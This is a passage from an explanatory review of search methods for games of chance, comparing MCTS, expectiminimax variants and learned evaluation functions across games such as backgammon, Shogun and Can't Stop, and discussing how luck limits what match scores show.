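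Shogun strongly affects the averages. Excluding it reverses the order of MCTS with a learned evaluation and classic expectiminimax, which average 0.6 and −3.4 over the other seven games. Unbounded Expectiminimax stays ahead of both with 5.1.

In backgammon, all versions of expectiminimax scored close together, between −7 and 2 at 10 seconds and between −3 and 4 at 1 second. Hauk and colleagues likewise found that deeper search added little when the evaluation function was good. MCTS with random playouts won only about 3% of its backgammon matches. Tesauro and Galperin had also found that random players worked poorly in rollouts. Random games of backgammon can last hundreds of turns, so few fit into 10 seconds.

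Lanctot and colleagues also included EinStein würfelt nicht! and Can't Stop in their four-game test. MCTS won in EinStein würfelt nicht! because the other searches had a poor evaluation function. With learned evaluations, classic expectiminimax and MCTS both scored 2 in that game.

### What open-loop search loses

Open-loop MCTS, which plans without reacting to the dice, scored on average 12 points lower than ordinary MCTS at 10 seconds and 13 points lower at 1 second. Both versions used the same evaluation functions, so the difference measures how much planning this way lowers the score.

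The loss was about 20 points in Shogun and Martian Dice and between 16 and 17 in backgammon and both versions of Kingdomino. In Martian Dice, the best symbol to set aside depends on the latest roll, which a fixed plan can't take into account. But the best move in Can't Stop also depends on the roll, and the open-loop version did no worse there, so the need to react to rolls doesn't explain all the differences.

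Even with this handicap, open-loop MCTS won about 40% of its matches. The program replans every turn, after the current roll is known, and the evaluation function already averages over later rolls.

### Evaluation and search

Replacing random playouts with a learned evaluation raised MCTS's score by 48 points at 10 seconds and 59 points at 1 second. Among the methods that had a learned evaluation and could react to random events, the best and worst were only about 15 points apart at 10 seconds. So on average, the evaluation function mattered far more than the choice of search.

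This was not true of every game. The learned evaluation added only 12 points in EinStein würfelt nicht! and 8 in Can't Stop. In Shogun, Unbounded Expectiminimax finished 81 points ahead of MCTS when both used the same evaluation functions.

MCTS may also have been at a disadvantage. It needs values between 0 and 1, so Cohen-Solal and Cazenave rescaled the evaluations by the highest and lowest values seen in practice. If most positions lie well inside that range, the differences between moves become small, and the exploration term can outweigh them. They tuned the exploration constant for each game, and the choice of constant had a large effect. In Azul, MCTS scored −83 with a constant of 2.83, 24 with 0.044 and −51 with 0.011. In backgammon and Shogi the smallest constant they tried worked best, so an even smaller one might have done better.

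The choice of search matters much more in games without chance. In similar experiments on 22 such games, Cohen-Solal found a gap of 54 points between the best version of Unbounded Minimax and MCTS with a learned evaluation. The same two methods, without completion, were 6 points apart in the games of chance. Batching improved Unbounded Minimax by 34 points in the games without chance, but improved expectiminimax by only about 6 points in the games of chance. The experiments used different games and a different standard opponent, but those differences alone probably don't explain gaps this large.

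Among the eight games, the new method also did best in the three where chance had the smallest share, Shogun and the two versions of Kingdomino. But eight games, two of them nearly the same, are too few to establish a rule.

Luck can produce this pattern even if better search finds much better moves. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, measured its effect in 15 tabletop games. They used 200 seeds to fix the random events, and for each seed they had equally strong MCTS programs play 1,000 matches without seeing the coming events. In Can't Stop, the first player's winning rate varied by up to 52 percentage points between seeds. In Connect 4, which has no random events, it varied by 8, roughly what sampling error would produce. When the dice decide so many matches, better moves can change fewer results.

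Goodman and colleagues also found that the seed usually mattered more as the players became stronger, because strong players waste fewer of the advantages luck gives them. The scores in the eight-game study are therefore a poor measure of how much better one program's moves were. Measuring the value lost per move, as Tesauro and Galperin did in backgammon, would separate move quality from luck.

### Comparisons still to make

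The study included no program that skipped search and simply chose the move with the best evaluation, so its results can't show how much any of the searches improved on the evaluation function alone. The 10-second and 1-second series can't show this either, because both sides always had the same amount of time. Search helped considerably in 2048 and in doubles Pokémon battles, where Guei and Yu compared it with the evaluation function alone.

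The study also left out MCTS with a learned policy, the form used in AlphaZero and Stochastic MuZero. The study's training method produces only evaluations, not move probabilities. The ranking of MCTS therefore applies only to the version without a learned policy.

All the evaluation functions were trained with the same method. Its search, *Descent Expectiminimax*, works like Unbounded Expectiminimax except that each iteration continues to the end of the game. The evaluations may therefore suit Unbounded Expectiminimax better than they suit MCTS.

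The earlier paper by Cohen-Solal and Cazenave shows that the search used in training affects how well a network plays. They trained networks for EinStein würfelt nicht! for 30 days each with three different searches, then had them all play using classic expectiminimax. Networks trained with Descent Expectiminimax won 53.9% of their matches, those trained with classic expectiminimax 48.8%, and those trained on games whose dice rolls were fixed and known in advance 47.3%. Because every network played with the same search, this tournament can't show whether a network works best with the search that trained it. To find out, researchers would have to train evaluation functions with several searches and test each function with every search.
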